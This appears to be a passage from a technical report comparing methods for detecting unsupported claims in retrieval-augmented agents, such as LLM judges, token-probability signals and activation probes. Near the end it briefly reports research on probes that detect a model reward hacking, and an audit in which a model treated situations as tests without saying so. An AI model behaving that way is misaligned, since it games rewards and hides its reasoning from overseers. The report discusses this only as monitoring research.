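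In early tests, LLM judges flagged far too many answers. Niu and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the RAGTruth answers with a labelled error, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had one. On the business overviews, it caught every answer with an error, and 64.3% of the answers it flagged had one. Since roughly two-thirds of all the overviews contained an error, it must have flagged nearly all of them. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, did considerably better overall after Niu and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth.

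By 2026 the advantage of training was less clear. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a carefully written prompt, with a small model they had trained for the task. The trained model had a higher F1 than Claude on RAGTruth's question answering (0.671 against 0.617), but a lower one on their own dataset, TRIVIA+ (0.663 against 0.694). Adding three worked examples to Claude's prompt made almost no difference, and using an automatic prompt improver made its results slightly worse.

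In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested newer judges on RAGTruth (*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, 2026). One was GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, and five were "decision models", which choose among fixed verdicts and give a probability for each, without writing text. The table compares two of these judges with older verifiers on nearly the same answers, all scored against RAGTruth's original labels. The precision and F1 in the last two rows are calculated from the error rates Liu and colleagues report.

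| Verifier | Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Niu and colleagues, 2024 | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | Niu and colleagues, 2024 | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| RAG-HAT, a trained Llama-3-8B from 2024 | Kovács and Recski, 2025 | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | Kovács and Recski, 2025 | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
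| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 64% | 94.1% | 76% |
| Perplexity Decider, a decision model | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 92% | 68.5% | 79% |

GPT-6 Sol surprisingly still has a lower F1 than a 13-billion-parameter model from 2024, probably in good part because of the labels. It flagged about 500 answers that the original annotators had marked clean, while Perplexity Decider flagged only about 55. Yu and colleagues later found errors in 676 of the answers marked clean. If the new labels are right and the errors marked originally are also real, GPT-6 Sol may have caught as many as 86% of all the answers with errors, compared with at most about 43% for Perplexity Decider.

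GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider have the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%. But they make opposite mistakes, so an airline worried about false promises and a company worried about blocking good replies would choose differently. GPT-6 Sol took two seconds and cost about 0.4 cents per answer. Perplexity Decider took a third of a second per answer and cost nine cents for all 2,675 answers.

### Tests on newer answers

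RAGTruth's answers date from 2023, so even the 2026 results measure how well new judges find mistakes made in 2023. Niu and colleagues found that detectors caught evident errors more often than subtle ones. If today's errors are subtler, the same verifiers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues replayed 500 real customer service conversations that a company's existing bot had failed to handle, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the models' answers. The judge flagged 17.5% of GPT-5.5's own text answers for making an unsupported or distorted statement or breaking a response rule. It flagged 68.6% of the answers from Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, and 8.6% after they trained that model to keep to its evidence.

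The researchers calibrated the judge against human labels. They also had professional assessors look for critical errors in live conversations, which gives a partial check on the judge's figures for three trained versions of the agent:

| Version of the agent | Answers flagged by the judge | Conversations with a critical error, by assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Trained on GPT-5.5's example answers | 13.6% | 3.1% |
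| Trained to match the style of staff replies | 23.5% | 2.8% |

The judge and the assessors agreed on the best version. The judge rated the third much worse than the second, but the assessors found them about equally prone to critical errors. A company that picks an agent by a judge's flags should also check for serious harm to customers, because an agent with more flags may not cause more harm.

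Agents can also make mistakes in the steps before an answer. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested an LLM judge on trajectories, the full records of agents' steps, from industrial multi-agent workflows. Against human labels, the judge had a recall of 92.2% and a precision of 79.7%. In another 32 cases, the judge and the human annotators both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. A judge like this could select trajectories for a person to review, but the reviewer couldn't rely on it to identify the faulty step.

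### Local and global checks in RT4CHART

Yu and colleagues designed RT4CHART for contexts with many sentences, where a judge that reads everything at once can overlook a subtle contradiction, and a judge that reads one passage at a time can miss evidence elsewhere. RT4CHART does both. Their example is a subscription policy with four sentences, slightly shortened here:

1. Only the free-trial plan is eligible for the promotional extension.
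2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

An agent answers that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days, that verification is not required, and that the trial includes priority email support. (The agent contradicts itself, which makes the example easier to follow.)

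In the local check, the software divides the context into overlapping windows, such as sentences 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. An LLM judge compares each claim with each window and labels the claim entailed, contradicted or not in context. The software then merges the labels by a fixed priority. A claim is contradicted if any window contradicts it, entailed if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it, and not in context otherwise.

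The claim that verification isn't required contradicts sentence 2, so the local check catches it in two windows. The claim about the extension follows from sentences 1, 2 and 4 together, but no window contains all three, so the check wrongly finds no support for it.

The global check then gives the judge the full context. For a claim without local support, the judge searches from scratch. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the judge gets that window as a hint but must find the evidence again in the full text, since another sentence may change the meaning. Here the judge combines the three sentences and corrects the extension claim to "entailed". The claim about priority email support stays unsupported. The worst-claim rule makes the whole answer contradicted.

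Yu and colleagues ran their main tests with windows of 25 sentences that overlapped by 10, and used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, as the judge. RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.776 on RAGTruth++ and 0.845 on their own relabelled set. The best competing detector, a commercial scorer from Vectara, reached 0.424 and 0.724.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the whole context and answer in a single prompt, it already reached an F1 of 0.727 for whole answers on RAGTruth++. Splitting and double-checking added about 0.05 to that score. They improved the detection of faulty words much more, raising the F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. RT4CHART's extra steps are therefore much more useful to someone who has to review or correct the answer than to a company that only wants to know whether to block it.

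The global check raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 65.5% to 71.8% but made no difference to the overall F1 on the larger set. Changing the judge to GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, had a larger effect. F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 0.795 on the larger set, because the new judge caught nearly every error but also raised many more false alarms.

RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer. Yu and colleagues recommend it for audits after a company changes its prompts, search or model. They don't report how long a check takes, which would matter to a customer waiting for a reply.

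### Bad splits, scattered evidence and numbers

A bad split can produce the wrong verdict even when the judge makes no mistake. One claim in the *Detecting and Repairing* study was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the 15 years but not the date, and the verifier gave the whole claim a support probability of zero. A finer split would have put the date and the possible prison term in separate claims.

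Splitting too finely causes the opposite error. The airline's agent could correctly write, "If we cancel your flight, you'll get a full refund." Splitting that sentence in two produces a claim that the airline is cancelling the flight and a claim that the customer will get a refund, both unsupported. A splitter must therefore keep a condition with its consequence.

Yu and colleagues compared splitting an answer into claims one sentence at a time with splitting the whole answer at once. The F1 scores were almost the same, 0.844 against 0.839. Sentence-by-sentence splitting caught more errors but raised more false alarms. They preferred it because each claim stays linked to its sentence, so the software can show a reviewer which sentence is wrong.

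When the evidence is scattered over several passages, the verifier can read the full context, as in RT4CHART's global check, or use a model like MiniCheck that was trained to combine information from several sentences. Shrinking RT4CHART's windows from 25 sentences to 15 lowered its precision from about 77% to between 64% and 68%, presumably because more supported claims were checked against only part of their evidence.

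Numbers are hard to check because a statement can be wrong even when every figure in it appears in the source. In a RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". A simple program can reject any number that doesn't appear in the source, and the *Detecting and Repairing* pipeline applies this check to the claims it rewrites. The check would catch the airline's invented five days but miss the ultrasound error.

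People overlook such errors too. Of the spans that Yu and colleagues added to RAGTruth, 25% were mistakes in numbers or logic. For a calculation that matters, such as whether 24 hours have passed since a booking, ordinary code is better than any of these verifiers.

Negation and other contradictions also remain hard to detect. RT4CHART identified only 41% of the answers that contradicted their context, and the single prompt to GPT-4o mini identified 28%. When RT4CHART reported a contradiction, it was right 63% of the time. It may still have flagged many of the other contradictory answers, because it can label a claim as unsupported instead. The reply would then be blocked, but the reviewer would get the wrong reason.

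### Long contexts

Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ did worse when the context was longer than 5,000 characters, about two pages. The F1 of their trained model fell from 0.725 on short contexts to 0.504 on long ones. The plain LLM judge's F1 fell least, from 0.712 to 0.621.

Working through the context in windows is the obvious remedy, but RAGTruth's inputs are too short to test how well it works on very long contexts. The longest has 2,632 tokens by Kovács and Recski's count, which is within LettuceDetect's limit of 4,096. Stoianov and colleagues built a support agent with a knowledge base of 47,000 tokens, and an agent that has made dozens of searches and tool calls can also accumulate a long context.

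A company can shorten the task by giving the verifier only the passages that the agent cites or that best match the claim. This also lowers the cost, but it brings back the risk of leaving out an exception that makes the claim false.

### Judges that share the agent's blind spots

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that an LLM judge has the same bias towards plausible statements as the agent it checks, because both are language models. If the agent writes "refunds take five days" because it sounds plausible, the judge may accept it for the same reason. The paper also notes that a judge with a 95% catch rate misses one in twenty unsupported answers. If a tenth of all answers are unsupported, the judge misses one in every 200 answers overall, which can still mean thousands of errors a month at a large company. The paper promotes its own multi-layer checking system, but the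 arithmetic applies to any judge.

Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft each reply, check its own draft for unsupported claims and broken rules, and then write a final version. This lowered the share of flagged answers only from 17.5% to 15.8%. The judge that flagged the answers was also GPT-5.5, so a separate call to the same model can find problems that remained after its self-check. Errors that the model can't recognize in either role wouldn't appear in these figures.

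The usual advice is to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's, but judges from different families can disagree widely. In the *Detecting and Repairing* study, three judges checked the same 916 answers after a model had rewritten their unsupported claims. Qwen labelled 65% of the answers as hallucinated, Llama 71% and Gemma 98%, though all three ranked the study's repair methods in the same order. A judge's percentage therefore means little on its own, but its comparison of two versions of an agent deserves more trust.

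Using several judges doesn't automatically help either. Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote among three decision models did worse on RAGTruth than the best one alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Consulting a second model only when the first was unsure raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the cut-off for "unsure" on the same answers they scored, but the gain remained when they chose it on separate answers.

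People can review cases where model judges and human labels disagree, and they often side with the models. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original labels didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. They read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. They also didn't review summaries on which both models and the original annotators agreed, so they would have missed any error that seemed plausible to all of them.

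## Signals in the model's probabilities and internal activity

Verifiers that compare an answer with its sources need a model or program that can judge whether the sources support it. Other methods calculate a risk score from numbers that a language model already computes when it writes or reads an answer, such as the probability of each token. The score usually comes without an explanation.

### Token probability and perplexity

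Perplexity summarizes how predictable a stretch of text was to a model. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, context) ),

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the n tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 4 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

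If the model gave the three tokens in the airline agent's promise that the money will arrive "within five days" probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.80, the perplexity is about 2.3, which is low. But the retrieved context contains nothing about payment times. The phrase is predictable because it is common in companies' writing about refunds, which was in the model's training data. Perplexity can't distinguish this kind of confidence from confidence that comes from the retrieved documents. A supported sentence with an unusual name or fare code can easily have a higher perplexity than an invented one.

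In tests on RAGTruth, perplexity was a weak signal. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) reports an AUC between 0.597 and 0.666 for ranking single sentences by perplexity, depending on which model computed the probabilities. Ranking them by length alone gave about 0.55. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scored whole answers and reports an AUC of 0.509 for Llama-2-7B, no better than chance, and 0.624 for Llama-3-8B. It lists the same perplexity results for Llama-2-13B as for Llama-2-7B, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

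### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that is guessing may give a different answer the next time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and compares the original answer with the new ones. It gives a high risk score to any sentence that the new answers contradict.

Semantic entropy, which researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the sampled answers by meaning, so "within a day of booking" and "up to 24 hours after you book" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, the score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If seven of ten samples contain a 24-hour cancellation window and three contain a 48-hour one, the entropy is 0.61, compared with zero if all ten have the same meaning.

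Both methods miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model learned in training that refunds take five days, all ten samples may contain that figure, and the unsupported claim gets the lowest possible risk score. SelfCheckGPT can also flag a supported detail that the other samples happen to leave out or replace.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT caught only 41% of the RAGTruth answers from Llama-3-8B that contained errors. The repeated sampling is also slow. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) measured 28.5 seconds per question with ten samples, compared with 5.3 seconds for a GPT-4o judge. Semantic entropy probes avoid the extra samples by using a simple classifier trained to estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity. In Sun and colleagues' tests, they reached an AUC between 0.70 and 0.81 on RAGTruth. They presumably also miss consistent errors,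 since they estimate the same entropy.

### Scoring a sentence with and without its context

To find out whether the documents made a sentence more likely, a program can have a model score the same sentence twice, once with the retrieved context in the prompt and once without it. The mean log-likelihood gap is

gap = (1/n) × Σ [ log p(token | earlier tokens, context) − log p(token | earlier tokens, no context) ].

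A large gap means the documents made the sentence much more likely. A small gap is a reason to suspect the sentence, because the model would have given it about the same probability without the documents.

The table shows this calculation for "within five days", with invented probabilities. The middle column uses the airline's real context, which doesn't give a payment time. The last column adds a passage saying that refunds take five days.

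| Token | No context | Airline's context | Context that gives five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| within | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| five | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| days | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Gap** | | **0.06** | **0.69** |

For the airline's context, the gap is (log 1.1 + log 1.1 + log 1) / 3, or 0.06. With the extra passage, it is (log 1.5 + log 4.5 + log 1.19) / 3, or 0.69, so the context doubled each token's probability on average. Most of that increase comes from the word "five", the only one of the three that a reader would need to look up.

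The model that scores the sentence can be different from the one that wrote it, so a company whose agent runs on a closed model can use a small open model as the scorer. But the gap then measures how much the scorer relies on the context, which may differ from how much the agent relied on it when writing the reply.

The method can fail in two main ways. First, it can flag a correct, supported answer if the scoring model gives that answer a high probability even without the documents. For example, a model gives "Tokyo" a probability close to 1 as the capital of Japan whether or not a document says so, so the gap is close to zero. Second, the method can miss an unsupported sentence that shares words with the documents. The airline's policy passage contains "cancel" and "full refund", so it could raise the probability of the agent's false promise that the customer can still cancel for a full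 refund.

### Bouke's comparison with trained verifiers

Researchers had already used this gap to score whole summaries and answers. Bouke tested whether it could identify individual unsupported sentences, using 600 RAGTruth answers with 4,191 sentences, 534 of them unsupported. Half of the answers had a labelled error. Bouke held out the answers for 40% of the source documents as a test set, so the AUCs come from 1,591 sentences, 213 of them unsupported.

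Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters served as scorers. Without any training, the gap reached an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 and beat perplexity with every scorer. The largest scorer did best, but the smallest was less than 0.03 behind.

Bouke then split each context into five chunks and rescored the sentences with each chunk removed in turn. A classifier that combined these results with the gap, perplexity and sentence length reached 0.773 with the 14-billion-parameter scorer. The table compares this classifier with MiniCheck, the small fact-checker described earlier, and with a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge. The last column gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations per sentence.

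| Method | AUC on RAGTruth | Operations per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 0.717 | 0.43 trillion |
| Classifier, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 0.773 | 17.9 trillion |
| MiniCheck, reading the full context | 0.831 | 0.72 trillion |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 20.4 trillion |

The gap with the smallest scorer has an AUC of 0.717 and needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's compute. The classifier needs almost as much compute as the judge. MiniCheck weakens the case for either version because it ranks sentences much better than the gap with the smallest scorer and needs only 1.7 times as much compute. The gap is mainly useful when a company has no trained fact-checker that suits its language or documents, and Bouke's tests, all in English, don't show how well it works in that situation.

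Measuring the gap for each sentence separately improved the results. When Bouke gave every sentence the gap of its whole answer, the AUC with the largest scorer fell from 0.745 to 0.690. For finding answers with at least one bad sentence, the lowest sentence gap gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap. One invented sentence hardly changes a long answer's average gap or its share of supported claims.

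The classifier detected additions and contradictions about equally well on RAGTruth, with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.777. It did worse on TofuEval's meeting summaries (0.711) and RAGBench's short answers to questions (0.634). The gap alone scored 0.603 on RAGBench. Bouke's explanation is that scorers can often answer RAGBench's factual questions from memory. The question format doesn't seem to be the problem, since the classifier did at least as well on RAGTruth's question answering (0.800) as on its other tasks. But RAGBench also had the longest contexts, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them. The trained fact-checkers did no better than about 0.65 on RAGBench, and the judge reached 0.714.

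The chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most is also a candidate source for that sentence. Three annotators looked at these chunks for 120 supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and another 24% partly did. The method can fail when two passages contain the same rule, because removing either one barely changes the probability.

Adding the sensitivity scores to weaker verifiers raised their AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, but it didn't improve the judge or MiniCheck with the full context. On TofuEval it made the judge worse. Bouke recommends using the gap to choose sentences for human review and advises against using it to block replies automatically. An airline's reviewer could then start with "within five days" instead of reading every reply from the beginning.

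### Attention, copying and recall

Some methods examine what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For each token, it maintains a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. Within each layer, small components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved context. The layer's feed-forward network then adds more, a step researchers associate with facts the model learned in training. The numbers these components produce as the model runs are called activations.

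The simplest signal is the share of the model's attention that goes to the context, which Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, uses to predict whether the generated text is supported. Low attention is a reason to suspect an answer, but the answer can still be wrong when attention is high. For example, the airline's model could attend strongly to the 24-hour rule and still apply it to a ticket booked three days ago.

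ReDeEP, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, measures copying from the context and recall from training separately. Its external context score works in three steps for each attention head:

1. Find the 10% of context tokens that the head attends to most.
2. Average their hidden states from the last layer.
3. Compute how similar this average is to the hidden state of the current answer token.

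The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The software converts the hidden states just before and after the network into next-token probabilities and measures the difference between the two distributions. The risk score is a weighted sum of the parametric knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of the external context scores, using the layers and heads whose scores correlate most with labelled errors.

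In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on supported answers than on answers with errors. The feed-forward networks in the later layers made larger changes in answers with errors. But the two kinds of answer overlap a great deal on these measures. On RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.733 with scores computed over tokens and 0.746 with scores computed over chunks of text. RAGAS, a package of prompted checks, reached 0.729 on the same answers. ReDeEP did better on Llama-2-13B, with 0.818 for tokens and 0.824 for chunks.

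Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace each part of the answer back to the earlier text that influenced it most. They pass the part and its apparent sources to a small trained classifier, which decides whether the part is supported. They find that unsupported parts depend more on what the model has just written and less on the context. In the airline's reply, the trace might link "within five days" to the preceding promise of a refund, but not strongly to any document.

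### Sparse-autoencoder features in RAGLens

A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to one recognizable concept, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses these features in a detector called RAGLens. RAGLens runs the context and answer through a model, records each feature's strongest activation in the answer, and keeps the features that carry the most information about the human labels. A classifier then learns a separate curve for how the risk changes with each feature's strength, and adds up the results. Because the score is a sum, a reviewer can see which features raised it and at which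 words they were most active.

For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B raised the risk score. It was active on the phrases "at the age of 34" and "released in August" when the context gave no age or release date. Another feature lowered the score and was active on words the answer had taken from the context, such as "arrested". GPT-5 described each feature from 24 examples, so these descriptions are approximate.

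On RAGTruth, RAGLens beat ReDeEP, with an AUC of 0.841 versus 0.746 for answers by Llama-2-7B and 0.896 versus 0.824 for answers by Llama-2-13B. When Llama-2-7B was prompted to judge answers itself, its written verdicts were no better than chance, while a RAGLens detector using the model's features reached 0.881. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell". The activations do contain information missing from the written verdicts, but the comparison favours RAGLens, which learned from thousands of labelled answers while the prompted model had none.

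That training also makes RAGLens's performance depend on the type of text. A detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries had an AUC of 0.819 on other summaries and 0.825 on question answering, but only 0.644 on the business overviews written from database records. A detector trained on the overviews had an AUC of 0.539 on summaries, close to chance. When Xiong and colleagues trained on AggreFact, a collection of labelled summaries, and tested on RAGTruth, the AUC was 0.533. An airline whose replies combine policy passages with booking records would need labelled examples of both.

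### Reading the answer with a second model

ReDeEP needs the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which companies can't get from a closed service. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, run the finished answer and its source through a small open-weight model and use that model's activations instead. They tested seven such models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters.

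The software computes eighteen signals for each answer, including the amount of attention to the source, how evenly that attention is spread, and the strength of the feed-forward networks' output. Three of the signals detect individual answer tokens with little attention to the source, or attention that fades as the answer goes on. A set of classifiers learns from labelled answers how to combine the signals. The signals for attention to the source and its spread accounted for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the classifiers.

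Each reader's best AUC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. Singh and colleagues compare this with 0.733 for ReDeEP, but that figure covers only answers by Llama-2-7B, while their test includes answers from six models. The same token-level version of ReDeEP had already scored 0.818 on Llama-2-13B's answers. One of the eighteen signals is the output of a fact-checker from Vectara, so the result doesn't come from activations alone.

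Model size made little difference. The reader with half a billion parameters scored 0.825, about 0.01 below the best. Singh and colleagues call it surprising that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion, but the gap (0.824 to 0.819) could easily be chance.

The readers did worse on LLM-AggreFact, which they hadn't seen in training. Their balanced accuracy was between 67.1% and 69.9%, while a version of MiniCheck reached 75.0%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to document length, since they cut the sources to 1,200 characters in training and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Depending on the reader, between six and nine signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error in training now indicated a supported answer. A company that adds longer documents to its knowledge base could cause the same reversal without changing its agent or its detector.

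### LatentAudit and constructed errors

LatentAudit scores much higher than the other methods that use internal activity. Yu, Xing and Han take the hidden states of the answer's eight most distinctive words from a layer near the middle of the model and average them into one list of numbers. A separate program turns the retrieved context into a list of the same length. The risk score is the Mahalanobis distance between the two lists, which gives more weight to differences along directions that normally vary little. In their tests, 200 labelled examples were enough to align the lists and set the threshold.

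On medical questions from the PubMedQA dataset, this check reached an AUC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, close to a GPT-4o judge's 0.948, and added less than a millisecond per answer. But Yu, Xing and Han made the unsupported examples themselves, mainly by replacing the context with one that contradicts the answer. In practice, a model that writes a wrong answer has the real context in its prompt, and its errors often stay close to what the documents contain.

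Other methods in their comparison show how much this matters, because Sun and colleagues had tested them on RAGTruth's natural errors. All these AUCs are for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Constructed errors in PubMedQA | Natural errors in RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.722 | 0.624 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.882 | 0.709 |
| INSIDE, which measures the spread of hidden states | 0.908 | 0.650 |
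| LatentAudit | 0.942 | Not tested |

The three older methods score 0.10 to 0.26 lower on natural errors, and INSIDE falls behind SAPLMA. A similar drop would put LatentAudit between 0.68 and 0.84. This is a rough guess, because the two datasets have different kinds of questions and the two teams apparently implemented INSIDE differently. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with their readers, which scored above 0.997 on HaluEval, a dataset of planted errors, and at most 0.837 on RAGTruth. High scores on swapped contexts are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will catch an agent's own mistakes, or even to which detector will do best.

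Yu, Xing and Han also tested LatentAudit on contexts with some of the evidence missing. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining two documents, it separated supported answers from contradicted ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.986. When one of the two documents was missing, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86. The cases with a missing document are probably closer to an agent's natural errors, since most unsupported spans in RAGTruth are additions to a relevant context.

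One of their examples also raises a question about the labels. The answer claimed that a therapy reduces mortality, but the evidence was only that researchers had evaluated it in 100 patients. Yu, Xing and Han count LatentAudit's rejection of this answer as a false positive, but the rejection was correct by this report's definition of support.

### Correlation and cause

A signal that tends to accompany unsupported text may be unrelated to why the model wrote that text. This is especially clear with proxy analyzers, where the reader model's activity predicts an error it can't have caused, because the reader did not write the answer. The reader detects a mismatch between two texts, much as an entailment model does.

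A causal explanation is at least possible for methods that look inside the model that wrote the answer. Sun and colleagues argue that hallucinations occur when the feed-forward networks in later layers add too much recalled knowledge and the model loses information that its copying heads had found in the context. To test this, they added noise to the attention of the copying heads in Llama-2-7B while it processed supported answers, and separately amplified the suspected feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the probabilities of the supported answers significantly more than the same changes to other heads and networks did.

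This shows that the model uses these components when it produces supported text, but not that their failure causes the mistakes the model makes on its own. In a second experiment, which tests this more directly, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the risk score passed a threshold during generation. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the originals, which is evidence that the balance between the two contributes to some errors. However, this result relies on GPT-4o's ratings, and the change could also reduce errors that had a different cause.

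A related problem is that RAGLens's feature for unsupported numbers could simply respond to numbers in general, since they are often wrong in RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues report that the features they selected change when they edit the retrieved passages, which is evidence against this explanation. But this result doesn't show whether the feature helps produce the error or only responds to the mismatch.

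A company can decide whether to hold back a reply without knowing the cause, as long as the signal stays reliable. But a signal without a causal link can reverse when the documents change, as several did in the tests by Singh and colleagues. The cause also matters to engineers who want to fix the agent, because they can't tell from a low score for attention to the context whether to improve the search, rewrite the prompt or change the model.

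### What each method needs

Some methods need only the finished text, while others need the internal activity of the model that wrote it. Most also need labelled examples, at least to set a threshold.

| Method | Access | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities from the agent's model or from an open model that scores the answer | For the threshold |
| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy | Several more answers from the agent, and a way to compare their meanings | For the threshold |
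| Context gap | Any model that gives token probabilities for finished text | For the threshold |
| ReDeEP | Activations of the model that wrote the answer | To choose heads, layers and weights |
| LatentAudit | Activations of the model that wrote the answer | 200 in the main test |
| RAGLens | An open model that has a sparse autoencoder | To choose features and train the classifier |
| Proxy analyzers | A small open model | Tens of thousands in the published version |

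An airline that rents a closed model could still use most of these methods by running a small open model alongside it. Even a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that the answer is supported.

### Activity monitors in production

AI companies already monitor their models' internal activity, mostly for purposes other than catching ungrounded answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that look for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Both systems start with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Anthropic's system checks the model's input and output together, while Google DeepMind's checks only the input. Suspicious cases then go to a language model for a closer check that takes more compute. The same approach could flag ungrounded answers by giving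 every reply a score that takes little compute and sending the doubtful ones to an LLM judge.

Researchers have also built probes for agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to get its reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Cheating on a task may look quite different internally from misreading a booking record, so the result doesn't carry over directly to unsupported replies. Bouke, Singh, Xiong and their colleagues did not test tool calls. An engineer could compute the context gap for, say, the amount in a refund order, but would have to use the company's own records to find out whether it works for that purpose.

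According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic wants more monitors of this kind because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that only reads their text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. It uses two copies of a model, trained together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction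 and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible but be wrong.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has full access to its models' activations and a team that specializes in interpreting them. A company that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model has neither, so it would have even less reason to rely on such a signal alone when deciding whether to send a reply.

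## What a confidence score means and how it goes wrong

A check on the airline agent's reply might return a confidence score of 0.9. That number could come from token probabilities, repeated samples, a trained verifier, agreement among formal translations of a rule, or the model's own estimate. Developers tend to call all of these "confidence", so a reader can't tell from the name what is supposed to be 90% likely.

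### What the score is a probability of

A score can estimate whether an answer is correct, whether the retrieved context supports a claim, or whether a verifier's verdict is right. The airline's agent took its promise of 48 hours from last year's fare rules, so an accurate support score for that promise would be close to 1 and an accurate correctness score would be close to 0.

A score can instead measure a verifier's confidence in its own verdict. If a verifier labels a claim "unsupported" with 0.9 confidence, it gives the claim at most a 10% chance of being supported. A developer who stores only the number and sends everything above 0.8 would also send the claims that the verifier rejected most confidently.

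A verifier's overall accuracy can't replace any of these scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the verifier is right 93.5% of the time. But a claim it passes has a 97.7% chance of being supported, while a claim it flags has only a 64% chance of being unsupported.

Most research on confidence compares scores with a list of correct answers, so it tests how well the scores predict correctness. A company that wants a score for whether an answer is supported has to collect labels for support.

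### Calibration and expected calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches how often answers with that score are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every score p that occurs, where c is the score and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between the average score and the share of answers that were right, and then they average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

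ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × | share right in bin − average score in bin |.

Suppose the airline's agent gives 100 answers with only two different scores.

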